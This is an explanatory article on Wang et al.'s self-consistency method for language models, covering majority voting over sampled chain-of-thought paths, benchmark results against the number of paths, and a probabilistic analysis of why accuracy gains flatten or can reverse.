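# Self-consistency accuracy and the number of sampled reasoning paths in Wang et al. (2022)

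## What did Wang et al. measure, and how?

Self-consistency is a method for getting more accurate answers from a language model without training it further. The model works through the same question several times, with some randomness each time, and the most common answer becomes the final one. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues at Google proposed it in March 2022 and tested it mainly on arithmetic and commonsense questions. They also plotted accuracy with 1, 5, 10, 20 and 40 attempts per question. They advised users to start with 5 or 10, because in most cases accuracy "saturates quickly".

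### One chain of thought

The method builds on chain-of-thought prompting, which Wei and colleagues, including Wang, had described two months earlier in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). In few-shot prompting, the prompt includes a few solved examples, or exemplars, before the question. Each exemplar is usually a question followed directly by its answer, but chain-of-thought prompting adds the working between them. In the paper's example, the model has to work out how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the exemplar gives only an answer, the model wrongly answers 27. When the exemplar includes the working, the model writes out its own (23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9) and correctly answers 9. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, adding the working raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B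 from 17.9% to 56.9%.

Wei and colleagues used greedy decoding to produce one solution per question. A language model generates one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so asking the same question forty times produces the same text each time, including any arithmetic mistakes.

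Voting requires attempts that differ, so Wang and colleagues sampled each token at random according to its probability. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that sampling without restrictions made the language model GPT-2 drift into incoherence. At any point in a text, tens of thousands of tokens are each improbable, but their combined probability is high enough that sampling can pick one and derail the text. Two common settings reduce this risk.

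One is temperature. If $u_l$ is the model's raw score for token $l$, sampling at temperature $t$ gives that token the probability

$$p(l) = \frac{\exp(u_l/t)}{\sum_{l'} \exp(u_{l'}/t)}$$

Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at temperature 1. At 0.7 these become about 69%, 26% and 5%, and at 0.5 about 78%, 20% and 2%. As the temperature $t$ approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. The other setting, top-k truncation, keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. Holtzman and colleagues note from earlier work that lower temperatures improve the quality of text but reduce its diversity. A method that votes over several attempts needs some of both.

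### From many paths to one answer

The procedure has four steps.

1. Write a chain-of-thought prompt and put the test question at the end of it.
2. Sample $m$ outputs from the model, independently, with the same prompt each time. Each output is a sampled path: a chain of thought $r_i$ with a final answer $a_i$.
3. Cut each output off where the model starts to invent a further question, and read the answer that follows the words "The answer is". For arithmetic the parser takes the first number there; for commonsense questions it takes the whole string.
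4. Count the answers and return the most common one.

In symbols, the returned answer is

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}(a_i = a)$$

where $\mathbf{1}(a_i = a)$ is 1 if path $i$ ended in answer $a$ and 0 if it did not. The reasoning $r_i$ plays no part in the count. People usually call this a majority vote, though the winner can have well under half the votes.

The first version of the paper used a GSM8K problem about a woman whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes four into muffins and sells the rest at 2 dollars each, and the question is how much she makes per day. She sells nine eggs, so the answer is 18. The greedy output was 14, which is what the seven eggs she keeps would sell for. Five sampled paths gave 26, 18, 14, 18 and 18, where 26 comes from forgetting the muffins. The majority answer is 18, with three votes, although one path gave the same wrong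 answer as the greedy output.

When answers tie, the method returns the one that appeared first. In the duck example, the first path gives 26, the second gives 18, and the third gives a different answer, so the method still returns 26. The fourth path gives 18 a second vote, which corrects the result. Two paths therefore always score the same as one, since they either agree or tie. A third path changes the result only if its answer matches the second path's and not the first's. The published curves go straight from 1 path to 5, so they don't show that accuracy is flat from one path to two.

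The leftmost point of each curve is a single path sampled at random, whereas the paper's baseline is a single greedy output.

Accuracy is the share of questions on which the returned answer matches the reference answer, regardless of the reasoning. Ignoring the reasoning matters little for free-response arithmetic. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought from LaMDA-137B, another Google model, that had reached correct GSM8K answers, and found that at most two were correct by chance. They thought this was much more likely on multiple-choice and yes/no questions. Wang and colleagues give a yes/no example in which PaLM correctly denies that Albany, Georgia is the most populous Albany in the United States but cites slightly wrong population figures, and its answer still counts as a full vote.

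### Should likelier paths count for more?

A plain count treats all paths alike, although the model also supplies a probability for each. Wang and colleagues tried using it. In a weighted sum, each path adds its own probability to the total of its answer, and the answer with the highest total wins. The raw probability of a path is the product of its token probabilities. The length-normalised version takes their geometric mean instead:

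$$w_i = \exp\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log P(t_k \mid \text{prompt, question}, t_1, \dots, t_{k-1})\right)$$

Here $t_1, \dots, t_K$ are the $K$ tokens of path $i$.

On GSM8K with PaLM-540B, the plain count scored 74.4%, the length-normalised sum 74.1%, the unnormalised sum 59.9% and greedy decoding 56.5%. Wang et al. explain that the first two scores are close because the normalised probabilities of different paths are very similar, so weighting by them amounts to counting. They took this similarity as a sign that the model is poor at distinguishing its correct solutions from its wrong ones.

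The unnormalised sum collapses because every extra token multiplies a path's weight by a number below one. If tokens have a probability of 0.9 on average (in the geometric sense), a path of 60 tokens weighs about 68 times as much as a path of 100, so one short solution can outweigh dozens of longer ones. The result depends on a handful of highly probable paths, which is probably why it is so close to the greedy score.

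Sample-and-rank draws the same number of paths and returns the answer of the single most probable one. With OpenAI's code-davinci-001, extra samples improved its accuracy, but far less than they improved the majority vote's. The 0.3-point gap between the majority vote and the normalised sum is too small to justify choosing the vote on accuracy, but the vote is simpler and works on models whose operators don't reveal token probabilities.

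### The questions

The paper covers more benchmarks than the five below, but these supply its headline results.

| Benchmark | Content | Answer format | Test questions | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School maths problems that take several steps | Number | 1,319 | Near 0% |
| SVAMP | Short arithmetic problems with varied structure | Number | 1,000 | Near 0% |
| AQuA | Algebra word problems | One of five options | 254 | 20% |
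| StrategyQA | Questions with implicit steps, such as whether a pear would sink in water | Yes or no | About 2,290 | 50% |
| ARC | School science questions, in an easy and a challenge set | Usually one of four options | 2,376 easy, 1,172 challenge | About 25% |

Chance levels differ between the benchmarks, which affects what the scores mean. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, LaMDA-137B with chain-of-thought prompting got 20.6% on AQuA, about what random guessing would achieve, and 14.3% on GSM8K, where guessing would score zero.

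For arithmetic, Wang et al. reused the eight exemplars that Wei et al. had written by hand, except on AQuA, which had four of its own because it is multiple choice. The commonsense tasks had four to seven exemplars. Every path used the same prompt, so the paths differ only because of random sampling.

### The models and their settings

| Model | Parameters | Temperature | Top-k truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
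| UL2-20B | 20 billion | 0.5 | k = 40 |
| LaMDA-137B | 137 billion | 0.5 | k = 40 |
| PaLM-540B | 540 billion | 0.7 | k = 40 |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-001 and code-davinci-002) | 175 billion | 0.7 | None |

The 40 in the last column is the number of candidate tokens at each step, not the number of sampled paths. The settings also differ between models, so a steeper curve for PaLM than for LaMDA could be partly due to PaLM's higher temperature as well as its larger size. However, Wang et al. varied the settings on both models and found that the method still worked.

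Wang et al. use "GPT-3" to mean two engines from OpenAI's Codex line, which OpenAI had trained on computer code as well as prose. Wei and colleagues use the same label for a different engine, text-davinci-002, and list code-davinci-002 separately as Codex. The "GPT-3" rows of the two papers therefore report results for different models. With the same kind of prompt, text-davinci-002 scored 46.9% on GSM8K and code-davinci-002 scored 63.1%.

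Wang et al. released four versions of the paper, adding models along the way. The first, in March 2022, included LaMDA-137B and code-davinci-001. They added PaLM-540B in April and UL2-20B in October, and released the text for the ICLR machine learning conference in March 2023. A later version than the first also added the stronger code-davinci-002, which produced some of the gains reported in the ICLR abstract, including 6.4 points on StrategyQA and 3.9 on the ARC challenge set. People who cite the 2022 paper's results may therefore be referring to different sets of models, depending on which version they read.

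### Ten runs

Because sampling is random, scores vary slightly between runs of the experiment. Wang and colleagues ran it ten times, sampling 40 new paths per question each time, and reported the average score. LaMDA-137B, for example, scored 27.7% on GSM8K, plus or minus 0.2 percentage points.

That margin covers only the variation from sampling paths, not the variation from which questions are in the test set. With 1,319 questions, the choice of questions alone gives a score of 27.7% a standard error of about 1.2 points. AQuA has 254 questions, so each is worth 0.4 points, and the standard error is around 3 points for a model that gets half of them right. Comparisons along a single curve are more reliable than these figures suggest, since every point uses the same questions and a hard set lowers all the scores. But 254 questions give limited evidence of how much the method would gain on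 new algebra problems, no matter how many times the model is run on them.

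## How did accuracy change between 1 and 40 paths?

Voting over 40 sampled paths beat greedy decoding for every model on all five benchmarks, by 1.6 to 17.9 percentage points. The scores below come from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022). Each cell gives the greedy score and then the 40-path score, in percent.

| Model | GSM8K | SVAMP | AQuA | StrategyQA | ARC challenge |
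|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2-20B | 4.1 → 7.3 | 12.6 → 19.4 | 23.6 → 26.9 | 53.3 → 54.9 | 42.9 → 49.5 |
| LaMDA-137B | 17.1 → 27.7 | 38.9 → 53.3 | 17.7 → 26.8 | 65.4 → 67.8 | 55.1 → 59.8 |
| code-davinci-001 | 14.6 → 23.4 | 39.8 → 54.5 | 18.9 → 25.6 | 56.7 → 61.7 | 43.1 → 53.7 |
| PaLM-540B | 56.5 → 74.4 | 79.0 → 86.6 | 35.8 → 48.3 | 75.3 → 81.6 | 85.2 → 88.7 |
| code-davinci-002 | 60.1 → 78.0 | 75.8 → 86.8 | 39.8 → 52.0 | 73.4 → 79.8 | 83.6 → 87.5 |

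On GSM8K, PaLM's share of wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 25.6%, a cut of about two fifths with no change to the model.

All five gains in the final version's abstract come from code-davinci-002. PaLM had the same gain only on GSM8K, at 17.9 points. Code-davinci-001 gained more than code-davinci-002 on SVAMP (14.7 points) and the ARC challenge set (10.6 points), but from much lower starting scores.

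The gain from voting also depends on the greedy baseline, and reported baselines differ. On GSM8K, Wang et al. (2022) gave greedy scores of 17.1% for LaMDA and 60.1% for code-davinci-002, while Wei and colleagues had earlier reported 14.3% and 63.1%. Measured from the earlier scores, the gain would be 13.4 points for LaMDA and 14.9 for code-davinci-002. The wording of the exemplars matters less. With three different hand-written sets, PaLM's greedy score on GSM8K ranged from 54.0% to 56.5%, and the gain from voting ranged from 16.4 to 17.9 points. With no exemplars, only an instruction to reason step by step, voting raised PaLM's score from 43.0% to 69.2%.

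Wang and colleagues say that larger models gain more. This is mostly true in percentage points, until a model's accuracy is so close to 100% that it has little room to improve. Relative to their starting scores, smaller models gained more on GSM8K, with increases of 78% for UL2, 62% for LaMDA and 32% for PaLM.

Voting made almost no difference for models that could not do the task. In one test, models had to join the last letters of four words after seeing examples with only two. UL2 scored 0.0% with and without voting, and LaMDA scored 8.2% both times. In another, models had to say whether a coin was still heads up after four possible flips. UL2 went from 50.4% to 50.5%, about what guessing would give.

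### The points in between

Wang and colleagues published the intermediate points of most curves only as plots. They gave numbers for two UL2 curves in the final version of the paper and for some LaMDA curves in the first version, but the final version keeps only the 40-path scores from those LaMDA results. Most of these numbers are for GSM8K or MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems such as how many socks Sam has if he starts with 10, throws away 3 and buys 36.

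| Model and benchmark | Greedy | 1 path | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA, GSM8K | 17.1 | – | 21.1 | 24.3 | – | 27.7 |
| LaMDA, MultiArith | 51.8 | – | 62.7 | 70.5 | – | 75.7 |
| LaMDA, GSM8K, corrupted exemplars | 14.9 | – | – | 20.0 | 21.7 | 23.4 |
| LaMDA, GSM8K, equations only | 5.0 | – | – | 6.2 | 5.7 | 6.5 |
| UL2, AQuA | 23.6 | 19.7 ± 2.5 | 24.9 ± 2.6 | 25.3 ± 1.8 | 26.7 ± 1.0 | 26.9 ± 0.5 |
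| UL2, MultiArith | 10.7 | 9.5 ± 1.2 | 11.3 ± 1.2 | 12.3 ± 0.8 | 13.7 ± 0.9 | 14.7 ± 0.3 |

The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations over ten runs. For UL2 on MultiArith, the 40-path score is 15.0% in the paper's main results rather than 14.7%, a difference of one standard deviation.

Wang and colleagues corrupted the exemplars by replacing the numbers in the reasoning with random ones, leaving the final answers unchanged, so an exemplar might contain the line "7 + 6 = 5". This lowered LaMDA's accuracy with greedy decoding by 2.2 points. Sampling ten paths with the corrupted exemplars raised accuracy to 20.0%, above the 17.1% that greedy decoding reached with correct exemplars.

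For the equations-only test, Wang and colleagues reduced the reasoning in the prompt's examples to lines such as "3 + 2 = 5". Between 10 and 20 paths, accuracy fell by about seven questions out of 1,319. That drop is too small to mean much, but it shows that measured accuracy need not rise with every increase in paths. They suggest that the gain was small because equations are short and leave little room for the paths to differ.

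### Do 5 or 10 paths give most of the gain?

Wang and colleagues advise starting with 5 or 10 paths "to realize most of the gains". As a check, the table below gives the share of the 40-path gain achieved with fewer paths, calculated from the paper's printed numbers.

| Model and benchmark | Gain measured from | 5 paths | 10 paths | 20 paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA, GSM8K | Greedy | 38% | 68% | – |
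| LaMDA, MultiArith | Greedy | 46% | 78% | – |
| LaMDA, GSM8K, corrupted exemplars | Greedy | – | 60% | 80% |
| UL2, AQuA | Greedy | 39% | 52% | 94% |
| UL2, AQuA | One path | 72% | 78% | 97% |
| UL2, MultiArith | Greedy | 15% | 40% | 75% |
| UL2, MultiArith | One path | 35% | 54% | 81% |

Sampling 5 paths never gave half of the accuracy gain that 40 paths gave over greedy decoding. Sampling 10 paths gave more than half in four of the five cases, though only barely for UL2 on AQuA. The paper's advice that 5 or 10 paths can capture most of the gain therefore holds up fairly well for 10 paths and poorly for 5.

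The shares are higher when the gain is measured from one sampled path, because a single sampled path was less accurate than greedy decoding. For UL2, it was 3.9 points worse on AQuA and 1.2 points worse on MultiArith. UL2 gained 5.2 points on AQuA between 1 and 5 paths, but the first 3.9 only brought it level with greedy decoding. The plotted curve starts at one sampled path, so its steep early rise may lead readers to conclude that 5 paths are nearly enough. The greedy score is a better baseline for deciding whether to replace greedy decoding, and with 5 paths UL2 exceeded it by only 1.3 points on AQuA and 0.6 on MultiArith.

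The share of the gain that 5 paths give also depends on which greedy score is the baseline. With the 14.3% that Wei and colleagues reported for LaMDA on GSM8K, the share would be 51% instead of 38%.

The printed numbers come from the two weakest Google models on three arithmetic benchmarks, so they don't test the advice on the strongest models. The paper shows PaLM's curves only as plots, which can be read only approximately, and it has no curve for code-davinci-002, the model behind the abstract's figures. The advice also applies only to "most cases", so it could be right for PaLM even if it is wrong for UL2.

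The better reason to stop early is the computation that extra paths require. For LaMDA on GSM8K, the first 10 paths raised accuracy over greedy decoding by an average of 0.72 points each, and the next 30 raised it by 0.11 each. Going from 10 to 40 paths quadruples the sampling and adds 3.4 points. Whether that gain justifies the extra sampling depends on how serious a wrong answer would be.

### Where does the curve flatten?

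In every series with enough printed points to compare, the accuracy gain per added path shrinks as the number of paths grows. The gain per doubling does not always shrink. With corrupted exemplars, LaMDA gained 1.7 points from 10 to 20 paths and another 1.7 from 20 to 40. UL2 on MultiArith gained 1.0, 1.4 and 1.0 points over its last three doublings. Neither series had levelled off by 40 paths. UL2 on AQuA looks much flatter, gaining only 0.2 points in its last doubling.

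"Saturates quickly" thus describes one of these curves fairly and the others loosely. The paper's wording also changed between versions. In the first version, Wang and colleagues tied their remark about saturation to 40 paths. In the final version, they tied it to the advice to begin with 5 or 10, but also wrote in the results section that sampling more paths, for example 40, "leads to a consistently better performance". Both statements can be true if accuracy keeps rising ever more slowly.

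*Evaluation is all you need* (2024), a guide to using open models for annotation in the social sciences, repeats Wang and colleagues' recommendation of five to ten paths as a way to keep costs down. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, instead says that diminishing returns begin at around 40 samples. The 2022 data can't support a threshold there, because Wang and colleagues tried no more than 40 paths and the gain per path was already falling well before that. *Tab-CoT* (2023), which introduced a prompt that lays out reasoning as a table, mentions only that the original work considered up to 40 paths.

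### Do the sampling settings matter?

To check whether the accuracy curve depended on the sampling settings, Wang and colleagues repeated the GSM8K test on PaLM with other temperatures, other values of k in top-k truncation, and nucleus sampling, which draws each token from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen threshold. They also varied temperature and k on LaMDA. They concluded that self-consistency is "generally robust" to these choices. They published the results as plots, so it is easier to tell that voting helped under all the settings they highlighted than to tell how many paths each setting needs.

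Wang et al. also tested LaMDA models of several sizes on GSM8K. Voting improved accuracy at every size, but less for the smaller models. They attribute this to abilities such as arithmetic appearing only once a model is large enough. Comparing LaMDA models isolates the effect of size better than comparing UL2 with PaLM, which also differ in architecture, training data and sampling temperature.

Randomness in the sampling mattered more than the number of votes. Wang and colleagues generated 40 greedy outputs from LaMDA, each with the exemplars in a different order, and voted over them. This raised accuracy on GSM8K from 17.1% to 19.2%, while voting over 40 sampled paths raised it to 27.7%. PaLM reached 59.6% with 40 reordered prompts and 74.4% with 40 sampled paths. Using both reordering and sampling gave 73.8%, no better than sampling alone, while sampling with 40 different sets of exemplars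 gave 75.4%.

### Beam search

Beam search is another way to get many outputs from one prompt. The program keeps a fixed number of partial texts, called beams. At each step it extends all of them and keeps only the most probable results. With one beam, this is greedy decoding. With more beams, the program searches more widely for a highly probable text, so if probability were a good guide to correctness, accuracy should rise with the number of beams.

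Wang and colleagues tested this on UL2, both by taking the answer of the most probable beam and by voting over all the beams.

| Benchmark and method | 1 beam | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA, most probable beam | 23.6 | 19.3 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 10.2 |
| AQuA, vote over beams | 23.6 | 19.8 | 21.2 | 24.6 | 24.2 |
| MultiArith, most probable beam | 10.7 | 12.0 | 11.3 | 11.0 | 10.5 |
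| MultiArith, vote over beams | 10.7 | 11.8 | 11.4 | 12.3 | 10.8 |

On AQuA, taking the most probable output from a wider beam search more than halved the accuracy. Voting over the beams instead brought accuracy to 0.6 points above greedy decoding, compared with 3.3 points for voting over sampled paths. Wang and colleagues explain that beams are too similar for a vote to correct much. On MultiArith with 5 outputs, both beam methods scored slightly higher than the vote over sampled paths (12.0% and 11.8% against 11.3%), but the gap was well within the spread between runs. Sampling scored higher from 10 paths onwards.

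The 10.2% on AQuA is also strange because it is worse than chance. Guessing among five options would get about 51 of the 254 questions right, while the most probable of 40 beams got 26. A model that always named an option would have to pick wrong ones systematically to score this low. More probably, many of the outputs named no option, though Wang and colleagues do not report how often that happened.

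### How much weight can the numbers bear?

Missing answers may also affect the main AQuA results. LaMDA's greedy score of 17.7% and code-davinci-001's 18.9% are both below the 20% expected from guessing. The shortfalls are only six and three questions, so they could be due to chance. But one greedy AQuA output that Wang and colleagues print in the first version names none of the five options, and such an answer can only count as wrong. With 40 sampled paths, some will almost certainly end in an option. Part of the gain on AQuA may therefore come from producing an answer the parser can read rather than from better algebra, though this inference rests on a single printed example and the low scores. If, for example, a tenth of greedy outputs named no option and voting replaced them with random guesses, accuracy would rise by 2 points.

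The small gains on AQuA are uncertain for a different reason. UL2's rise from 24.9% at 5 paths to 26.9% at 40 amounts to five questions. The standard deviation shrinks from 2.6 to 0.5 points over the same range, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy would vary with a different set of questions. If one question in ten changed between right and wrong as the number of paths increased, the standard error of the change in accuracy, including this variation, would be about 2 points on AQuA, as large as UL2's rise. On GSM8K it would be about 0.9 points, so LaMDA's rise of 3.4 points from 10 to 40 paths is much more reliable.

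Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) report this kind of uncertainty directly in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*. They used a paired bootstrap, redrawing their test sample 1,000 times and comparing the methods on the same redrawn items each time.

The missing points also cannot be calculated from the published accuracy figures. *Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026) shows that knowing which outputs are correct is generally not enough to determine the result of a vote, which also depends on whether the wrong outputs agree with one another. For example, if 16 of 40 paths reach the right answer, that answer wins when the other 24 are spread over many wrong answers but loses when all 24 give the same one.

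## Why does the curve rise and then flatten?

Voting over more paths raises accuracy on questions where the model's most likely answer is correct, and lowers it where a wrong answer is more likely. Each added path changes accuracy less as the number of paths grows, because on most questions the most likely answer already wins nearly every time.

### One question with two answers

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each path independently gives the correct one with probability $p$. A particular sequence of $n$ paths with $j$ correct has probability $p^j(1-p)^{n-j}$, and there are $\binom{n}{j}$ such sequences, one for each way of choosing which $j$ paths are correct. If $n$ is odd, the vote is correct when more than half the paths are, so its accuracy is

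$$P_n(p) = \sum_{j=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{j} p^j (1-p)^{n-j}$$

With three paths and $p = 0.7$, the chance of exactly two correct paths is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441 and the chance of three is 0.7³ = 0.343, so the vote is right 78.4% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for more paths, in percent.

| Chance that one path is correct | 1 path | 5 | 11 | 39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 70.0 | 83.7 | 92.2 | 99.6 |
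| 0.55 | 55.0 | 59.3 | 63.3 | 73.6 |
| 0.3 | 30.0 | 16.3 | 7.8 | 0.4 |

Sampling 40 paths gives the same accuracy as sampling 39. The fortieth path matters only if it creates a 20–20 tie, in which case the answer that appeared first is equally likely to be right or wrong. In *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, Liu (2026) notes that every even number of votes gives the same accuracy as the odd number before it.

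The calculation is the one behind Condorcet's jury theorem, an 18th-century result about majority decisions. The theorem assumes that votes are independent, which is doubtful for real jurors because they influence one another, but true of sampled paths by design. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, checked this on a log with five separate sessions of 256 paths per question and found that the model's success rate on a given question varied between sessions hardly more than chance would produce.

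The flattening has a simple cause. Two extra votes can change the result only if one answer leads by exactly one vote and both new votes go to the other. Counting the gains and losses from such reversals gives

$$P_{n+2}(p) - P_n(p) = \binom{n}{(n+1)/2}\,[p(1-p)]^{(n+1)/2}\,(2p-1)$$

The last factor determines whether accuracy rises or falls, since it is positive if $p$ is above 0.5 and negative if $p$ is below. The product of the other factors shrinks as $n$ grows, and each change in accuracy is eventually about $4p(1-p)$ times the previous one. That ratio is 0.84 for $p = 0.7$ but 0.99 for $p = 0.55$, so accuracy improves for much longer on the question with $p = 0.55$. The vote needs about 270 paths to be right 95% of the time on that question, compared with 15 when $p = 0.7$.

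### More than two answers

When there are more than two possible answers, the correct one can win the vote without a majority. If it has 35% of the probability and 13 wrong answers have 5% each, it wins with enough sampled paths, because each wrong answer is less likely. If a single wrong answer has 40%, the correct answer eventually loses, even though its probability on each path is still 35%.

Gui and colleagues calculate how much agreement among wrong outputs can affect the vote. They take a pool of 20 outputs, eight of them correct, and vote over nine drawn at random. The vote is right 20.5% of the time if the 12 wrong outputs all agree and 97.8% of the time if they all differ.

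As the number of paths grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability, so the vote settles on the most probable answer, called the modal answer. In *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a large sample to estimate the modal answer to each of a set of maths questions. As they added samples to a smaller vote, the share of questions on which it picked that answer rose towards 100%, and accuracy rose too.

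The sampling temperature changes the probability of each answer, so it can change which answer is most likely. Li and colleagues found that higher temperatures made single paths less accurate but raised the accuracy that voting eventually reached, often up to a temperature near 1.0. With few paths, lower temperatures worked better. A curve measured at one temperature therefore doesn't show the highest accuracy that voting could reach with that model.

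### How many paths does a question need?

The answer depends mainly on the margin, which is the probability of the modal answer minus that of the runner-up. For a question with $A$ possible answers and margin $\gamma$, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, prove that

$$\Pr[\text{the vote misses the modal answer}] \le (A-1)\,e^{-n\gamma^2/2}$$

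Their proof compares the modal answer with one rival at a time. Each path adds 1 to the modal answer's lead, subtracts 1 or leaves it unchanged, and on average it adds at least $\gamma$. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that a sum of independent bounded quantities falls far from its expected value. Here it implies that the lead after $n$ paths is zero or negative with probability at most $e^{-n\gamma^2/2}$. Adding this probability over all $A - 1$ rivals gives the bound.

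With two answers and 40 paths, the bound at a margin of 0.4 ($p = 0.7$) is about 4%, while the exact chance of a miss is 0.4%. At a margin of 0.1 ($p = 0.55$), the bound is 82%, which is too loose to be useful, and the exact chance is 26%. The bound can be even looser with many answers. In the example with 13 wrong answers at 5% each, it exceeds 100% at 40 paths, although the correct answer wins more than 99% of the time.

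The bound is more useful for showing how the required number of paths grows as the margin shrinks. It depends on the square of the margin, so halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of paths needed for the same reliability.

### From one question to a benchmark

As the number of sampled paths grows, accuracy on a benchmark approaches the share of questions whose modal (most probable) answer is correct. Bay and Yearick call this share the modal ceiling. Sampling more paths cannot raise it, because each question's modal answer stays the same.

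In a toy benchmark of two-answer questions, a sampled path has a 0.7 chance of being correct on half the questions, 0.55 on a quarter and 0.3 on the remaining quarter. The table shows how many percentage points each group contributes to the overall score.

| Questions | 1 path | 5 | 11 | 39 or 40 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half, at 0.7 | 35.0 | 41.8 | 46.1 | 49.8 | 50.0 |
| A quarter, at 0.55 | 13.8 | 14.8 | 15.8 | 18.4 | 25.0 |
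| A quarter, at 0.3 | 7.5 | 4.1 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Overall score | 56.3 | 60.8 | 63.9 | 68.3 | 75.0 |

Most of the early gain comes from questions where each path has a 0.7 chance of being correct. Going from 1 to 5 paths, these questions add 6.8 points to overall accuracy, while the questions at 0.55 add only 1.1 and the questions at 0.3 subtract 3.4. By 40 paths, the 0.7 and 0.3 groups have almost stopped changing. Sampling more paths could add another 6.7 points, with 6.6 of them coming from the questions at 0.55.

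This slow tail is easy to miss on a plot because going from 20 to 40 paths adds only 2.3 points. Reaching 74% would take about 300 paths, so a curve that looks flat at 40 may still be well below its ceiling if the benchmark has many questions with small margins.

### How accuracy can rise and then fall

Roitman's claim that accuracy "improves monotonically" with the number of paths is true of the toy benchmark, but a small change to the benchmark makes it false. If the middle group has a 0.45 chance of a correct path instead of 0.55, the score rises from 53.8% with one path to 57.4% with 17, then falls to 56.5% with 40. As more paths are added, it approaches 50%, which is lower than the score with one path.

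Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, proposed this kind of mixture to explain curves they measured with GPT-3.5. They call a question easy if unlimited voting would give the right answer and hard if it would give a wrong one. Adding votes raises accuracy on easy questions and lowers it on hard ones. If the chance of a correct sample is closer to 0.5 on the hard questions than on the easy ones, accuracy on the hard questions keeps falling after accuracy on the easy ones has levelled off, so a curve that rises at first eventually turns down.

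For a benchmark with a share $\alpha$ of easy questions at $p_1$ and the rest hard at $p_2$, Chen and colleagues derive the number of votes at which such a curve peaks:

$$K^* = 2\,\frac{\ln\left(\dfrac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\dfrac{2p_1-1}{1-2p_2}\right)}{\ln\left(\dfrac{p_2(1-p_2)}{p_1(1-p_1)}\right)}$$

The altered toy benchmark has three groups of questions, but Liu's analysis reduces it to two. Equal numbers of questions with a 0.7 and a 0.3 chance of a correct vote average 50% accuracy for any number of votes, because the gains on one group match the losses on the other. Removing these pairs leaves equal numbers of questions at 0.7 and 0.45. The formula then predicts that accuracy peaks at 16.9 votes, close to the actual peak at 17.

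Accuracy can also fall first and then rise, as Chen and colleagues found in a simulation where each sample had a 0.65 probability of being correct on easy questions and 0.1 on hard ones. Liu extends the analysis to any mix of two-answer questions and shows that the curve can change direction infinitely often, although its rises and falls never add up to more than 50 percentage points.

Liu also proves a limit on extrapolation. If researchers sample 40 paths for each of many two-answer questions and record which are correct, they can estimate the average accuracy of voting with up to 40 paths. But two benchmarks can produce the same pattern of records and still have different curves beyond 40 paths, so predicting accuracy there requires an assumption about how difficulty varies between questions.

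With more than two possible answers, accuracy can rise and then fall even on a single question. Suppose each path has a 34% chance of reaching the correct answer, a 36% chance of reaching one particular wrong answer, and a 30% chance of reaching one of many other wrong answers. With 40 paths, those other answers almost never win the vote, and the correct answer wins about 44% of the time, up from 34% with one path. With 1,000 paths it wins only about 22% of the time, and its chance keeps falling towards zero as more paths are added. Some of the gain at 40 paths can therefore come from questions that voting would get wrong with enough paths.

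### Finding the right answer without choosing it

If each path is correct with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ paths is correct is $1-(1-p)^n$. Researchers use the term "coverage" for the average of this chance over a benchmark. Coverage never falls as paths are added, because an extra path can't remove a correct answer. On a question with $p = 0.3$ and two possible answers, five paths include a correct one 83% of the time, but the majority vote returns it only 16% of the time. With more paths, the chance of including a correct answer approaches 100%, while the chance that the vote returns it approaches zero.

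Bay and Yearick used stored outputs to measure the gap between coverage, the share of questions with at least one correct sample, and voting accuracy. With 10,000 samples per GSM8K question, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer to essentially every question, but voting accuracy levelled off at 87%. With 256 samples per question on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct reached 88% coverage but only 45% voting accuracy.

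Turning coverage into accuracy requires a way to recognise the correct answer, such as a proof checker or a test suite for code. Coverage is also a poor measure of ability when questions have few possible answers. A program that answered yes or no at random would soon reach nearly 100% coverage on StrategyQA.

### Do correct paths agree more than wrong ones?

Wang and colleagues based self-consistency on the hypothesis that correct reasoning paths, even when they differ, lead to the same final answer more often than incorrect paths do. This is plausible for arithmetic, where different mistakes usually produce different numbers, as in the duck problem.

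Bay and Yearick's MATH-500 results show how much scattered errors can help voting. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, but the correct answer was the most common one on 45%. So more than half of the accuracy from voting came from problems on which most paths were wrong.

The hypothesis fails when many paths share a mistake. If half the paths in the duck problem forgot the muffins and 35% were correct, the wrong answer of 26 would win the vote, and extra paths would make that error more certain. Chen and colleagues give a real case from a fact-checking benchmark, where GPT-3.5 chose the correct label 34% of the time and one wrong label 56% of the time.

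The answer format also matters. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so the correct one needs more than half the probability to win in the long run. On an open-ended arithmetic question, 35% may be enough because the wrong answers can split the remaining votes. This may partly explain why voting helped PaLM less on StrategyQA than on GSM8K, although PaLM also had less room to improve on StrategyQA.

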